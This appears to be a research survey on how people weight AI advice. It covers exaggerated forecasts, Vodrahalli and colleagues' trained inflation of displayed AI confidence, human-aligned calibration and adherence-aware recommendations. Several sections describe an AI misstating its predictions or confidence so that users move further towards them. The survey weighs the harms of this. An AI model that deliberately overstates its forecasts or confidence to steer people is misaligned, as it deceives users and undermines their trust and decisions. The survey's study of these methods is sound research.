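Yaniv argues that people move only part of the way towards advice because they know the reasons for their own estimate but not for the advisor's. If so, people who know more should discount advice more, because they can think of more evidence for their own view, and he found this in all three studies. He rejects the idea that people just overrate themselves or feel committed to their first answer, since neither easily explains why they discount advice less when they know less.

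*Algorithm appreciation* counts somewhat against this explanation. Its participants knew nothing about how the algorithm worked, yet they gave it more weight than other people, whose reasoning they could at least imagine. In *Judgmental aggregation strategies depend on whether the self is involved*, Soll and Mannes (2011) directly compared two explanations for the extra weight people give their own estimates: access to their own reasons and belief in their own superiority. Neither fully accounted for it. Participants often ignored advice when they revised their own estimate but averaged when they combined two other people's estimates, even though they had the same feedback about accuracy.

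*Why Does Advice Discounting Occur?* attributes discounting to confidence in the first answer combined with low trust in the advice. Logg and colleagues found no link in their first experiment between people's confidence and the weight they gave the advice. But each participant made only one estimate, so the experiment couldn't show whether the same person takes more advice on questions where they feel unsure. *Behavioural responses to advice contexts* questions whether discounting is a mistake. People in an experiment would earn more by taking more advice, but trusting others too much can do serious harm in ordinary life, and people may bring that caution into the experiment.

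These explanations imply different changes to an advisor. If people don't know the advisor's reasons, the developer should show those reasons. If people don't trust the advisor, showing its past accuracy may help more. If they are attached to their own first estimate, neither change may help much.

### Ignoring, adopting and compromising

An average weight of 0.3 could mean that everyone moves 30% of the way, or that 30% of people adopt the advice and the rest ignore it. Soll and Larrick (2009) found that when people revise an estimate, they tend to choose either their own number or the advisor's, or to average the two, although averaging usually works better than choosing.

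Yaniv's first study shows the same mixture, with very few people close to the average weight of 0.27. Of its 450 answers, 58% had a weight of 0.3 or less, 20% were between 0.4 and 0.6, and 22% were 0.7 or more. For the overall average to be 0.27, the lowest group must have averaged roughly 0.1 or less, so many of those answers can barely have moved.

The weights in Logg and colleagues' first experiment had standard deviations of 0.35 for advice labelled as human and 0.37 for advice labelled as algorithmic. An even spread between 0 and 1 would give 0.29, so the weights must have clustered towards the ends. Himmelstein reanalysed their data and other studies and found three peaks in the weights. He therefore models the response in two stages. People first decline the advice, adopt it or compromise, and only those who compromise then decide how far to move.

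Helmer and colleagues applied a model of this kind to more than 100,000 responses from 49 studies. Compromise was the most common response overall, and full adoption was fairly rare. The proportions varied greatly between studies and between people, and in some studies more people declined advice than compromised. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* emphasizes averaging more, but repeats Soll and Larrick's warning that the mean weight people give to advice can hide a mixture of strategies.

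### The case for exaggerated advice

Suppose for now that everyone does compromise, and always by the same weight *w*. With *m* for the advice, *h* for the person's own estimate and *y* for the truth, the final estimate is

**(1 − *w*) × *h* + *w* × *m***

If the loss is the square of the final error, it is zero when the final estimate equals *y*. Solving for the advice gives

***m* = *y* + ((1 − *w*)/*w*) × (*y* − *h*)**

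The best advice overshoots the truth, in the direction away from the person's initial estimate. If a manager expects to sell 80 units, the true figure is 100, and *w* is 0.3, honest advice of 100 leads to a final estimate of 86. The formula instead gives advice of 100 + (0.7/0.3) × 20, or about 147, and a manager who moves 30% of the way from 80 to 147 arrives at 100.

When people average their own estimate with the advice, part of their own error remains in every final estimate, and the advice can cancel it. With yes-or-no acceptance, the final decision is either the person's or the AI's, so one can't offset an error in the other, and a constant acceptance rate doesn't affect which advisor is best.

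Averaging can also reverse the ranking of two honest advisors. Suppose the person's typical error is 20. Advisor A has a typical error of 8, but its errors have a correlation of 0.8 with the person's. Advisor B has a typical error of 10, and its errors are unrelated to the person's. None of the three is too high or too low on average. The table shows the average squared error of the final estimate, which would be 400 without advice.

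| How the person responds | With A | With B |
|---|---|---|
| Always moves 30% of the way | 256 | 205 |
| Adopts 30% of advice at random, ignores the rest | 299 | 310 |

Advisor A is more accurate than advisor B on its own, and it is still better if people accept or reject advice at random. B is better if people average the advice with their own estimates, because A tends to be wrong in the same direction as the person.

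A developer can train for a fixed weight with ordinary regression by replacing each *y* in the training data with the exaggerated target. This works with squared error because the team loss is *w*² times the squared distance between the model's output and that target. A model trained this way exaggerates only as far as it can predict the person's error. If managers regularly underestimate Christmas sales, for example, it learns to overstate them. If their errors are as likely to be high as low, and nothing in the data shows which, the exaggerations cancel out and the best advice is the unexaggerated prediction. An advisor that sees the person's first estimate can adjust the exaggeration to each case.

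### When the assumed weight is wrong

Advising the manager 147 works only if the manager gives the advice a weight of 0.3. If the weight is 0.6, the final estimate is 0.4 × 80 + 0.6 × 147, or about 120, which is as far from the truth as the manager's initial estimate of 80. Honest advice would have led to a final estimate of 92.

Advice designed for a weight of 0.3 leaves a smaller error than honest advice if the true weight is below about 0.46, and a larger error if it is above. The average weight in Logg and colleagues' first experiment was 0.45 for advice labelled as an algorithm's, and Bailey and colleagues found 0.48 for advisors who seemed good. People could therefore easily give an AI advisor with a strong reputation a weight above 0.46. Overestimating the weight is safer than underestimating it, because it only makes the advisor exaggerate less than it should.

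An advisor that uses the correct average weight can still give bad advice if people's weights differ. The exaggeration factor is the distance from the person's estimate to the advice, divided by the distance from that estimate to the truth, so honest advice has a factor of 1. The best factor is 1/*w* when everyone has the same weight *w*, but it becomes the average weight divided by the average squared weight when weights vary. In the following table, the average weight is always 0.3, and the middle row uses the standard deviation of 0.35 that Logg and colleagues found for advice labelled as human. Without advice, the squared error would be 400.

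| How people respond | Best advice | Squared error if the advice is 100 | Squared error if the advice is 147 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone moves 30% of the way | 147 | 196 | 0 |
| Weights vary as in the experiment | 108 | 245 | 544 |
| 30% adopt the advice, 70% ignore it | 100 | 280 | 933 |

If people only ignore or adopt advice, the best advice is the truth, whatever the average weight, because advice has no effect on those who ignore it and those who adopt it end up with the answer they were given. With the spread of weights seen in the experiment, the best advice is only slightly exaggerated, and it reduces the squared error from 245 to about 231. Advice of 147 would be worse than no advice. The calculation assumes that the advisor can't tell in advance who will compromise. If it could, it would have a reason to exaggerate only to them.

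Exaggerating advice also has a limited effect when the weight people give it falls with distance. For the more accurate participants in Yaniv's second study, multiplying each average weight by the average distance gives a movement of about 8 years for near advice, 13.5 for intermediate and 16 for far. The far advice was 44 years more distant than the intermediate advice but moved people less than 3 years further. The three weights lie almost exactly on a straight line. If that line continued, movement would peak at about 16 years, with advice 84 years away, and more extreme advice would move people less. To correct an error of 20 years, a developer who assumed a constant weight of 0.33 would give advice 60 years away, but these participants would have moved only about 15 years.

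An advisor may even need to understate its forecast if the manager ignores advice that is too far from their own view. Suppose the manager adopts any forecast within 12 units of their own and ignores the rest. Both 100 and 147 are then too far from the manager's 80 to have any effect, and the best advice is 92. Ballyk, who studies human advisors in a laboratory game, similarly defines the best recommendation as the one that most benefits the decision-maker among those they will accept. *Good for the Many or Best for the Few?*, by Dove, Balestra and colleagues, describes a similar dilemma in apps for route planning and well-being, which can offer the advice most likely to work if followed strictly or advice that more people will adopt. A developer who knows only that the manager usually ends up short of the advice can't tell whether to overstate the forecast or understate it.

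Exaggeration could also change the weight. *Advice Taking in Decision Making* (Yaniv and Kleinberger, 2000) found that people form an opinion of an advisor quickly, and that a good reputation may be easier to lose than to gain. A manager who repeatedly sees forecasts of 147 followed by sales of 100 has good reason to give them less weight. If the weight falls to 0.2, the formula gives a forecast of 180, which would overshoot sales by even more. The manager might also compare forecasts with a colleague. If the colleague's estimate for the same product is 110, an advisor designed for a weight of 0.3 tells the manager 147 and the colleague 77.

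An honest advisor can instead try to earn more weight, for example by showing people its track record. If the manager's weight on the advice rises from 0.3 to 0.48, honest advice brings the final estimate to about 90 instead of 86. This gain is smaller than the one exaggeration could produce, but a correct forecast of 100 can't move anyone past the true value, however much weight they give it.

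## Adjusting the confidence that people are shown

An advisor that exaggerates a forecast can make people's estimates less accurate. In a yes-or-no decision, a developer can instead keep the recommendation unchanged and exaggerate the AI's confidence in it. Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022), in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, trained a function that changes only the displayed confidence. It learned to overstate the confidence, which made people's final decisions more accurate on most tasks.

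### Whether people respond, and how far they move

The study reused the four tasks (paintings, cities, sarcasm and income) from the earlier experiments with human and AI labels. Each task had 32 two-choice questions. Participants answered by moving a pointer along a line, with one answer at each end and complete uncertainty in the middle. The AI's advice then appeared as a mark on the same line, and participants could move the pointer again.

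| Task | Participants | Accuracy before advice | Accuracy after advice | Responses that moved | AI's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paintings | 68 | 63.7% | 75.5% | 52% | 90% |
| Cities | 79 | 70.7% | 77.1% | 56% | 87.5% |
| Sarcasm | 49 | 72.7% | 76.1% | 35% | 78% |
| Income | 50 | 70.1% | 73.6% | 47.5% | 78% |

People left the pointer where it was about half the time, so Vodrahalli and colleagues model the response in two stages. The activation stage gives the probability that a person moves the pointer by more than a small amount, and the integration stage predicts how far an activated person moves it. This resembles the two-stage models of the weight of advice, but it models changes in a person's confidence in an answer. Someone who becomes surer of their original answer counts as activated, so activation is not the same as acceptance.

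Each stage is a small neural network with 12 inputs, including the person's first confidence, the AI's confidence, whether the two agree, and the person's age, education and opinion of AI. The activation network reached an AUC above 0.81 on participants it had not seen, which means that more than 81% of the time, it gives a response that moved a higher probability of moving than one that didn't. The integration network explained 73% of the variation in how far activated people moved (R² = 0.73). Its typical error was still an eighth of the length of the line, which is enough to predict the wrong side of the middle for an unsure person.

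The activation network predicts that people respond most often to advice that is confident and wrong. This is because most people's first answers are right, so wrong advice usually contradicts them, and many then become less sure without changing their answer.

### Training two numbers

The function that changes the display works on log-odds, the logarithm of the odds that the recommendation is right. At 80% confidence, for example, the odds are 4 to 1. The function has two adjustable numbers, *s* and *k*:

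**displayed log-odds = *s* × original log-odds + *k***

With *s* = 1 and *k* = 0, the displayed confidence doesn't change. Increasing *s* mainly affects advice that is already confident, while increasing *k* also raises the confidence of advice that is close to a guess. Neither number can be negative, so the recommended answer stays the same.

| Original confidence | Displayed with *s* = 2, *k* = 0 | Displayed with *s* = 1, *k* = 1 |
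|---|---|---|
| Just above 50% | Just above 50% | 73% |
| 60% | 69% | 80% |
| 80% | 94% | 92% |
| 90% | 99% | 96% |

Vodrahalli and colleagues first fitted the two behaviour networks to the recorded responses and then froze them. To train *s* and *k*, they fed the altered confidence for each recorded case into the frozen networks, which predicted the probability of activation, *p*, and the person's new response. The loss for the case is then

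**(1 − *p*) × loss(first response) + *p* × loss(predicted new response)**

This is the earlier team loss with the person's revised response in place of the recommendation, and without a penalty for effort. Because the networks are differentiable, the training program can work backwards through them to find how a small change in *s* or *k* would affect the loss. It then adjusts only those two numbers. The developer needs the AI's outputs but not access to the model itself. Every user gets the same function, so the developer doesn't need users' personal details once training is over.

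Training produced a large *k*, so the display never shows low confidence. This can help when the advice is right. Suppose someone gives the right answer a probability of 40% and moves 30% of the way towards advice. If the AI recommends that answer and displays 70%, the person ends at 49% and still chooses wrongly, but if it displays 90%, they end at 55% and choose correctly. The exaggeration does equal harm when the advice is wrong, because it can move someone from 60% on the right answer to 45%. It helps overall only if it corrects more answers than it spoils, which it did in this data because the AI was more accurate than the participants.

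In simulation, the altered display raised final accuracy by 1.9 points when the advice was 79% accurate. The same function raised it by 0.7 points when the advice was 75% accurate and by 3.1 points when it was 85% accurate. These simulations can't detect mistakes in the behaviour model, because the same model guided the training and generated the simulated responses.

### Results with real participants

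Vodrahalli and colleagues then recruited 50 people in the United States for each task and randomly showed them either the AI's original confidence or the altered version. The altered version increased people's accuracy and their confidence in the right answer on nearly all tasks, with larger gains on paintings and cities, where the AI was most accurate. The share of responses that people changed rose by about 3 percentage points on average, compared with the 9 points predicted by the simulation.

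The same function also worked on people in the UK, with 50 participants per task. Accuracy rose by 8.5 points on paintings and 1.7 on cities, and by 5.2 points over the two tasks combined. Vodrahalli and colleagues did not test the sarcasm or income tasks in the UK, so they tested the transfer only on the tasks where the AI had its largest advantage over people. When they combined the US and UK results, the gain in accuracy was statistically significant (*p* = 0.009), and the evidence for a gain in confidence was much stronger.

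A further experiment on paintings, with 100 people, compared the trained function with displays that showed the same confidence every time:

| Display | Participants | Accuracy before advice | Accuracy after advice | Gain adjusted for first responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original confidence | 25 | 69.0% | 79.2% | 19.0 points |
| Trained function | 28 | 69.9% | 82.7% | 28.5 points |
| Always 75% | 23 | 63.2% | 79.8% | 26.5 points |
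| Always 97.5% | 24 | 70.3% | 81.5% | 29.1 points |

The last column gives equal weight to each level of first response, because the groups differed before they saw any advice. Both constant displays did about as well as the trained function, even though a constant display does not show which recommendations are less reliable. When the AI is right on 90% of the paintings, showing fairly high confidence every time may be enough. The groups are too small to rank the three altered displays.

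The "AI" in these experiments was the average of earlier participants' answers, and its confidence reflected how strongly they leaned one way, so it was unsure about questions that people find hard. A trained model may be confidently wrong about questions that people find easy, and exaggerating its confidence would make those mistakes more persuasive. Participants were also told that the AI was about 80% accurate. It was more accurate than that on paintings, so part of the exaggeration may only have made up for the low figure.

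Participants didn't find out during the experiment whether an answer was right, so they couldn't learn that the confidence was inflated. With feedback, someone shown 50 recommendations at 90% confidence would expect about five errors, but would see about ten if the true accuracy were 80%. In Dhuliawala and colleagues' experiments, as few as five such errors were enough to damage trust, and when the errors were confined to one type of question, people lost trust in the AI on that type.

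### When inflated confidence does harm

If *q* is the probability that advice is right when it contradicts a person's answer, each additional person who switches because of the display adds 2*q* − 1 right decisions on average. If the AI's errors are unrelated to people's, and the extra switches are typical of cases where people and the AI disagree, the accuracies above imply that *q* is about 84% for paintings and 57% for sarcasm. Ten extra switches would then produce nearly seven more right decisions on paintings, but only one or two on sarcasm.

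In the earlier example of a doctor who is right 90% of the time, *q* was 31%, so ten extra switches would result in about four fewer right decisions. Vodrahalli and colleagues tested no experts, which they list among the study's limits.

Their own theory also includes cases where the display should understate confidence. It assumes a simpler user, who adopts the AI's answer and confidence exactly if the displayed confidence exceeds their own by some margin, here 10 points:

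| Person's confidence | Person's accuracy | AI's true confidence | Best display | Accuracy with true confidence | Accuracy with best display |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 85% | Just above 90% | 80% | 85% |
| 70% | 90% | 85% | 80% or less | 85% | 90% |

The first person relies too much on their own judgement, and overstating the AI's confidence corrects this. The second is underconfident and should ignore the AI, but already follows it when shown its true confidence. A single function for everyone can't overstate the AI's confidence to the first person and understate it to the second.

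According to the theory, the displayed confidence should stay the same when the AI is close to guessing, because a person who adopted an inflated figure would become sure of an answer that is little better than chance. The trained function inflates the confidence of this kind of advice the most. It differs from the theory because the people in the data usually moved only part of the way toward the AI's advice, which limited the harm. Inflation would do more harm to users who take the displayed figure literally.

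Li and colleagues' results are consistent with this account. Their overconfident AI was right only 70% of the time, so persuading people to follow it more often led to more errors.

### The objection that this misleads people

Vodrahalli and colleagues acknowledge that changing the confidence can mislead the user in their experiments. They say the method is currently unsuitable for practical use and offer it as evidence that developers should model their users. Later they argue that developers could deploy it with an accurate enough model of human behaviour, and they compare the altered confidence figure to a nudge. A better behaviour model would reduce the errors that the method causes, but it wouldn't answer the objection, because it would also make the misleading figure more effective.

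One defence is that people misread probabilities, so an altered number may convey the true probability better than an accurate one. Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025) built a display on this idea in *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, using prospect theory, an account of how people perceive risk. If people treat a stated 90% as though it were 80%, the system displays 90% when the true figure is 80%. They tested this with 150 people who saw rain forecasts and 175 who judged loan applications. When they applied the correction to calibrated forecasts, people's actions followed the forecasts more closely than with calibration alone.

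Closer agreement with a forecast doesn't show that the decisions were better. The participants learned the outcome after each case, and their stated trust didn't change significantly, but each saw only 20 cases. If all 20 had displayed 90% when the true probability was 80%, each participant would have seen about four errors instead of two, a difference that is hard to notice.

A truthful probability also has an advantage over an altered one: people with different stakes can all rely on it. Suppose a needless operation is nine times as bad as a missed one. A surgeon should then operate only if the probability of disease is above 90%. If the display turns 80% into 92%, a surgeon who treats 92% as the actual probability will operate when they shouldn't. The developer could train a separate display for each set of stakes, but would have to know the stakes in advance.

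Showing people inflated confidence may also make them surer of themselves. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which participants' confidence in their own judgement followed the AI's expressed confidence, and stayed high after the AI was removed. If people reject advice when they feel sure, as in Mahmood and colleagues' model, an advisor that makes them surer of themselves could eventually reduce its own influence.

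A developer can also adjust the person's confidence instead of the AI's. In *Are You Really Sure?* (2024), researchers helped some participants calibrate their self-confidence. When these participants disagreed with the AI, they more often went with whoever was more confident, themselves or the AI.

### Truthful confidence that fits the person's own

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez propose changing the AI's confidence according to how sure the person is, while keeping it truthful. They prove that calibrated confidence can mislead a sensible person, and their proof includes a small example, shown here with illustrative numbers. The person must choose yes or no. Cases fall into six equally common kinds, and each cell gives the share of that kind in which the right answer is yes.

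| Person's confidence in "yes" | AI displays 40% | AI displays 50% | AI displays 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20% | – | – |
| Medium | 20% | 80% | – |
| High | 80% | 20% | 80% |

The AI is perfectly calibrated. When it displays 40%, for example, the three shares average 40%. The person's confidence is also informative: yes is right in 20% of cases when it is low, 50% when it is medium and 60% when it is high. The best rule is to answer yes in the three cells marked 80%, which gives the right answer 80% of the time. But when the AI displays 50%, the rule requires the person to answer yes if their own confidence is medium and no if it is high. Someone who never becomes less inclined to say yes as their own or the AI's confidence rises can't follow that rule, and can be right at most 70% of the time.

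This example lacks a property called human alignment. Under human alignment, "yes" must be correct at least as often in one group of cases as in another whenever both the person and the AI are at least as confident of "yes" in the first group as in the second. The alignment error measures how far the AI's confidence departs from this requirement.

A developer can achieve alignment through multicalibration, which here means calibrating the AI separately for each level of the person's confidence. In the example, the AI would display the 20% or 80% in each cell instead of its original figures. The person could then answer yes whenever it displayed 80%, and each figure would be accurate for the cases where it appeared. However, this method requires information about the person's confidence before the AI displays its own.

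Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez also prove that approximate alignment is enough for good decisions. If a right decision scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0, some sensible decision rule falls short of the best possible average score by at most 2.5 times the alignment error. An alignment error of 0.02 therefore lowers accuracy by at most 5 percentage points. The theorem shows only that such a rule exists, so people still have to find it.

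Their first evidence came from reanalysing 15,063 answers to the same four kinds of question, about paintings, cities, sarcasm and income. The AI was best aligned on cities, the only task where people with advice did better than the AI alone. They point out that the tasks differ in other ways too, so this doesn't show that alignment caused the difference.

They followed it with an experiment, *Human-alignment influences the utility of AI-assisted decision making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2025), for which they recruited 703 people to play a card game. In each of 24 rounds, participants saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 and guessed whether a card drawn at random from the pile was red or black. They then saw the AI's probability of red and could change their guess. The AI was equally well calibrated in the three main groups, but the researchers varied its alignment by biasing which cards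 participants saw.

When participants' first guess was not the best one, those in the two better-aligned groups switched to the best guess at least 15 percentage points more often than those in the worst-aligned group. When their first guess was the best one, the better-aligned groups kept it 1 or 2 points less often. Some of the 15-point difference is probably because the groups saw different cards. The researchers had biased the worst-aligned group's cards towards the AI's figure, so when the cards misled someone, the AI was often wrong in the same direction and couldn't correct them.

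A fourth group gives a cleaner comparison, because its members saw the same kinds of cards as the worst-aligned group but with an AI that the researchers had realigned by multicalibration. The largest alignment violation fell from 20 points to 12, and Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez found that the AI remained just as well calibrated. Participants made the best final guess only about 2 points more often than the worst-aligned group did, whether or not their first guess had been the best one. The evidence for this improvement was strong for those who started with the best guess and weak for the others.

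### How alignment makes learning easier

In the card game, the best sensible rule would have been almost equally accurate in every group, but the accuracy of people's actual guesses varied more between groups. Misalignment may therefore matter mainly because it makes a good rule harder to find. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment*, from May 2026, analyses how quickly a decision-maker can find one. In each of *T* cases, the decision-maker notes their own confidence, which has *H* possible levels, and the AI's confidence, which has *B* levels. They decide yes or no and then learn the right answer. Regret is how much less total reward they earn than someone who knew the best rule from the start.

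The paper proves that without alignment, for every learning method there is a problem where its regret is at least proportional to √(*H* × *B* × *T*). The best decision for one combination of confidences may give no information about the best decision for another, so the learner has to work out each one separately. Under perfect alignment, the best rule is for the decision-maker to say yes if the AI's confidence is above a cut-off that depends on their own confidence. Each case then provides evidence about every possible cut-off at that level of their confidence. The paper gives an algorithm whose regret is at most proportional to √(*H* × *T* × log *T*), which doesn't depend on *B*, the number of AI confidence levels. If *H* is small enough compared with *T*, the bound doesn't depend on *H* either and becomes √(*T* × log *T*).

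Suppose a display changes from 10 confidence levels to 100. Without alignment, the learner may need ten times as many cases to reach the same average loss per case. With perfect alignment, the guarantee stays the same.

These results apply to algorithms, which remember every case, and people may learn more slowly. In tests with simulated learners on data from the card game and the four earlier tasks, the paper's algorithm had lower regret than a method that treated each combination separately, except on the income task. Alignment was never perfect, but the algorithm needs only a weaker condition, that at each level of the person's confidence, yes becomes more likely as the AI's confidence rises. The income data did not meet this condition.

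Alignment depends only on the order of the AI's confidence figures, so inflating them with a function like Vodrahalli and colleagues' doesn't change it. The learner in this theory would find a higher cut-off, such as 92% instead of 80%, and make the same decisions as before. Inflation can therefore help only people who haven't yet learned what the figures mean. Realignment can still help people who have learned this.

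People can learn this way only if they find out the right answer whatever they decide, as the theory assumes they do. A bank that refuses a loan never finds out whether the applicant would have repaid it, and a doctor who withholds a treatment may not learn whether it would have worked. The paper leaves open how much alignment speeds up learning in those settings.

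## Advice in a series of linked decisions

In many decisions, a person's response to one recommendation changes what they need to decide next. For example, a driver who takes an unfamiliar road needs different directions afterwards from one who doesn't. By contrast, a radiologist who rejects an alert about one woman's scan doesn't change the next woman's scan. In a series of linked decisions, adherence is the probability that the person carries out a recommendation. The advisor has to allow for someone who follows its advice at one step and ignores it at the next.

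Suppose a delivery driver usually takes route B, which pays 6. Route A pays 10 if the driver also follows the advice at a later junction, and nothing otherwise. The driver follows each recommendation with probability 0.5 and otherwise does what they usually do. If the advisor recommends A, the driver takes B anyway half the time and earns 6. The other half of the time they take A, but follow the advice at the junction only half the time, so they earn 5 on average. The overall average is 5.5, less than the 6 they would earn without advice.

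If adherence is θ at both steps, recommending A is worth 10θ² + 6(1 − θ):

| Adherence (θ) | Value of recommending A | Value of recommending B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 5.1 | 6 |
| 0.5 | 5.5 | 6 |
| 0.6 | 6 | 6 |
| 0.8 | 7.6 | 6 |
| 1 | 10 | 6 |

For separate decisions, a constant acceptance rate doesn't change which of two advisors is better. In this example of linked decisions, the difference in value between recommending A and recommending B is θ × (10θ − 6). The first θ only scales the difference, but the second determines what route A is worth once the driver is on it. When the acceptance rate θ is below 0.6, the difference is negative and the best recommendation changes from A to B, even though the rate is the same at every step.

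### Planning for a person who reverts to habit

The usual model for linked decisions is a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of situations, called states, and the actions available in each. An action earns a reward and leads to another state. The next state may be random, but its probabilities depend only on the current state and the action. A policy assigns an action to every state. Its return is the total reward it earns on average, usually with later rewards counting for less.

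Grand-Clément and Pauphilet (2022), in *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice*, add a person to this model. The person has a habitual policy, and at each step follows the recommended policy with probability θ:

**actual policy = θ × recommended policy + (1 − θ) × habitual policy**

To find the best recommendation, they calculate the value of each state on the assumption that the person will be just as unreliable later on:

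**value of a state = θ × (reward and later value of the recommended action) + (1 − θ) × (reward and later value of the habitual action)**

The advisor chooses the recommendation that maximizes this value. In the example, it works backward from the junction, where the best advice is the turn with a reward of 10. This makes the junction worth 10θ, or 5 if θ is 0.5, so the advisor should recommend B at the start. Larger problems may have no last step, but a program can begin with a value of zero for every state and recalculate until the values converge. Standard methods are enough because the problem is equivalent to an ordinary Markov decision process in which each action has the blended consequences of recommending it.

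The person in this model either follows the advice exactly or does what they usually do. The model therefore leaves out partial compliance, though a driver advised to accelerate might accelerate only a little. *Learning Recommendations under Imperfect Human Compliance with Record-Level Differential Privacy* (2026) allows for partial compliance by letting the person's action be any random response to the recommendation and the situation.

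### Advice that ignores partial adherence

Grand-Clément and Pauphilet prove that for any adherence strictly between 0 and 1, there are problems where the best policy for a fully obedient person leaves a partly obedient one worse off than no advice would, by an arbitrarily large amount. In the small example they use for the proof, the person's habitual policy leads safely to a good final state. The recommended policy reaches the same state and collects a small bonus on the way, but it passes through an unfamiliar state where the person's habit leads to a permanently bad outcome. In medicine, that state could be a new treatment that the doctor isn't used to prescribing.

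When each reward counts half as much as one received a step earlier, the habit returns 0.5 and the advice returns 0.55 if the person always follows it. The advice's return falls to 0.455 at 90% adherence and 0.275 at 50%. Below 95% adherence, the advice leaves the person worse off than the habit, because the small bonus doesn't make up for the risk of getting stuck.

The loss in the proof grows without limit because later rewards count for more and more, which makes a permanent mistake increasingly harmful. But the return from the habit grows too, and in this example the loss is never more than half of that return. The theorem shows that high adherence alone doesn't make standard advice safe, but leaves open whether large losses are common.

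The adherence-aware recommendation can't do worse than the habit, because the advisor can always recommend the habit itself. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet also prove that the recommendation's return never falls as adherence rises, and that the best recommendation changes in jumps, as it does from B to A at 0.6. Once adherence passes some level below 1, the standard advice is best. A developer therefore needs to know only which range adherence falls in, not its exact value.

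They add that when adherence is close to zero, the best recommendation is the person's habit, but this isn't true in general. At very low adherence, the person will almost certainly go back to their habits after following any one recommendation, so the best advice is whatever helps most when followed just once. Route A doesn't help a driver who then goes back to their habits, but a reminder to refuel before a long trip does, even if the driver follows only one recommendation in a hundred. When decisions are separate, every improvement helps even if the person then goes back to their habits, which is why Grand-Clément and Pauphilet also find that adherence doesn't change the best advice there.

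### How much the habit matters

Grand-Clément and Pauphilet also calculated the loss in two stylised problems. In the first, a machine wears out through seven working conditions before it breaks, and the operator decides in each period whether to wait or repair it. With full adherence, the best policy is to wait in the first four conditions and repair from the fifth onwards. In the second, a doctor chooses a low, medium or high dose for a patient who moves between five levels of severity and may die. The best policy in this problem is to give a low dose at the two mildest levels and a high dose at the other three.

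| Decision | Habit | Standard advice is best if adherence is at least | Largest loss from standard advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | Never repair | 0.88 | 13.3% |
| Patient | Always a low dose | 0.82 | 6.5% |
| Patient | Always a medium dose | 0.51 | 1.0% |
| Patient | Always a high dose | 0.20 | About 0 |

The last column compares standard advice with the best adherence-aware advice, so a loss of 13.3% doesn't mean the operator would do better with no advice. The loss is large when the operator's habit is dangerous in the states where the advice matters most. Standard advice is to let the machine reach its fifth condition and then repair it, but this operator may keep waiting. When the operator's habit was to repair the machine once it broke, the loss was at most 0.5% for adherence of 0.35 or more, and at most about 4% for lower adherence.

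Adherence is often low enough for this to matter. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet cite a field experiment in which merchants overrode a decision tool 71% of the time, and a World Health Organization estimate that patients' long-term adherence to treatment for chronic illness is as low as 50%. However, these figures come from other settings and do not measure how dangerous people's habits are.

### Uncertain and uneven adherence

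A developer rarely knows θ exactly. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet consider the case where it lies in a known range, and look for the recommendation with the best worst-case return. They prove that the advisor can plan for the lowest value in the range, so the developer only needs a reliable lower bound.

The worst-case rule can be very cautious. If the driver's adherence is either 0.5 or 0.8, it recommends B, which always pays 6. Recommending A would pay 5.5 at the lower level and 7.6 at the higher, an average of 6.55 if the two are equally likely. The worst-case rule makes sense if a bad outcome would be intolerable, but a delivery company would probably prefer the higher average.

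The model can also handle adherence that varies by state or by recommendation. For example, doctors may override more often when a patient is critically ill, and people may be more willing to make small changes. It can allow for some uncertainty about the habit. But the basic random model assumes that whether a person follows one recommendation is independent of whether they follow the next. If half of all drivers follow every recommendation and the other half follow none, average adherence is still 0.5, but recommending A yields 10 for the first group and 6 for the second. The average is 8, which reverses the earlier recommendation. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet leave open how their model relates to random adherence that persists over time.

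### Learning adherence while advising

An advisor can also estimate adherence as it goes, but cautious advice may prevent this. If it recommends B to a driver who would take B anyway, the driver's choice doesn't show whether the advice influenced them. An advisor that plans for the lowest plausible adherence could therefore recommend B forever to someone who would have followed its advice all the way along route A.

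*Learning to Make Adherence-Aware Advice* takes the opposite approach. Its first algorithm is for an advisor that knows the environment and the person's habits but not their adherence, which may differ for each state and recommendation. It works as follows:

1. The advisor starts by assuming that the person will follow every recommendation.
2. It works out the best advice for that level of adherence and gives it for one whole episode, such as a trip or a game.
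3. It records which recommendations the person followed and lowers its estimates to the highest values that the record still makes plausible.
4. It repeats the second and third steps with the new estimates.

The advisor would begin by recommending A and stop once it was confident that adherence at the junction was below 0.6. Until then, a driver with adherence of 0.5 would lose an average of 0.5 per trip. Optimistic estimates of adherence work here because the best achievable return never falls when adherence rises. An advisor that plans with estimates that are too high therefore never underrates what good advice could achieve, and it collects the data to correct them by trying recommendations.

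The paper proves that, with high probability, the number of episodes in which the advice falls short of the best by more than ε is at most proportional to *H*²*S*²*A*/ε², ignoring logarithmic factors. *H* is the number of steps in an episode, *S* the number of states and *A* the number of actions. The bound for a general-purpose learning method is *H* times larger. The paper's guarantee is still too weak to reassure anyone who advises real people. In its test, a version of the game Flappy Bird with about 20 steps, 140 states and 3 actions, *H*²*S*²*A* is more than 23 million. Learning is usually much faster than such worst-case bounds, and in simulation the algorithm learned faster than a leading general method.

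The advisor can also stay silent, which can be useful even if there is no penalty for giving advice. Suppose a driver would brake 90% of the time without advice but follows a recommendation to brake only 70% of the time. In this model, a driver who ignores the recommendation does not brake, so the advice lowers the chance of braking from 90% to 70%. In Grand-Clément and Pauphilet's model, a driver who ignores the recommendation follows their habit and may still brake, so the advice raises the chance to 97%. A developer needs to know whether people who ignore advice do what they would have done anyway or something else.

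To make the advisor more selective, the paper subtracts a fixed penalty for each piece of advice. The advisor then speaks only if its advice now, followed by the best advice later, would earn more than silence for the rest of the episode by at least the penalty. Alternatively, the person can set a limit, such as three pieces of advice per game. A second algorithm, which doesn't need to know the environment or the person's habits, first explores wherever it is most uncertain. It can then compute nearly optimal advice for every penalty or limit from the same data. The number of episodes it needs to guarantee this is proportional to *H*⁵*SA*/ε², again ignoring some smaller factors.

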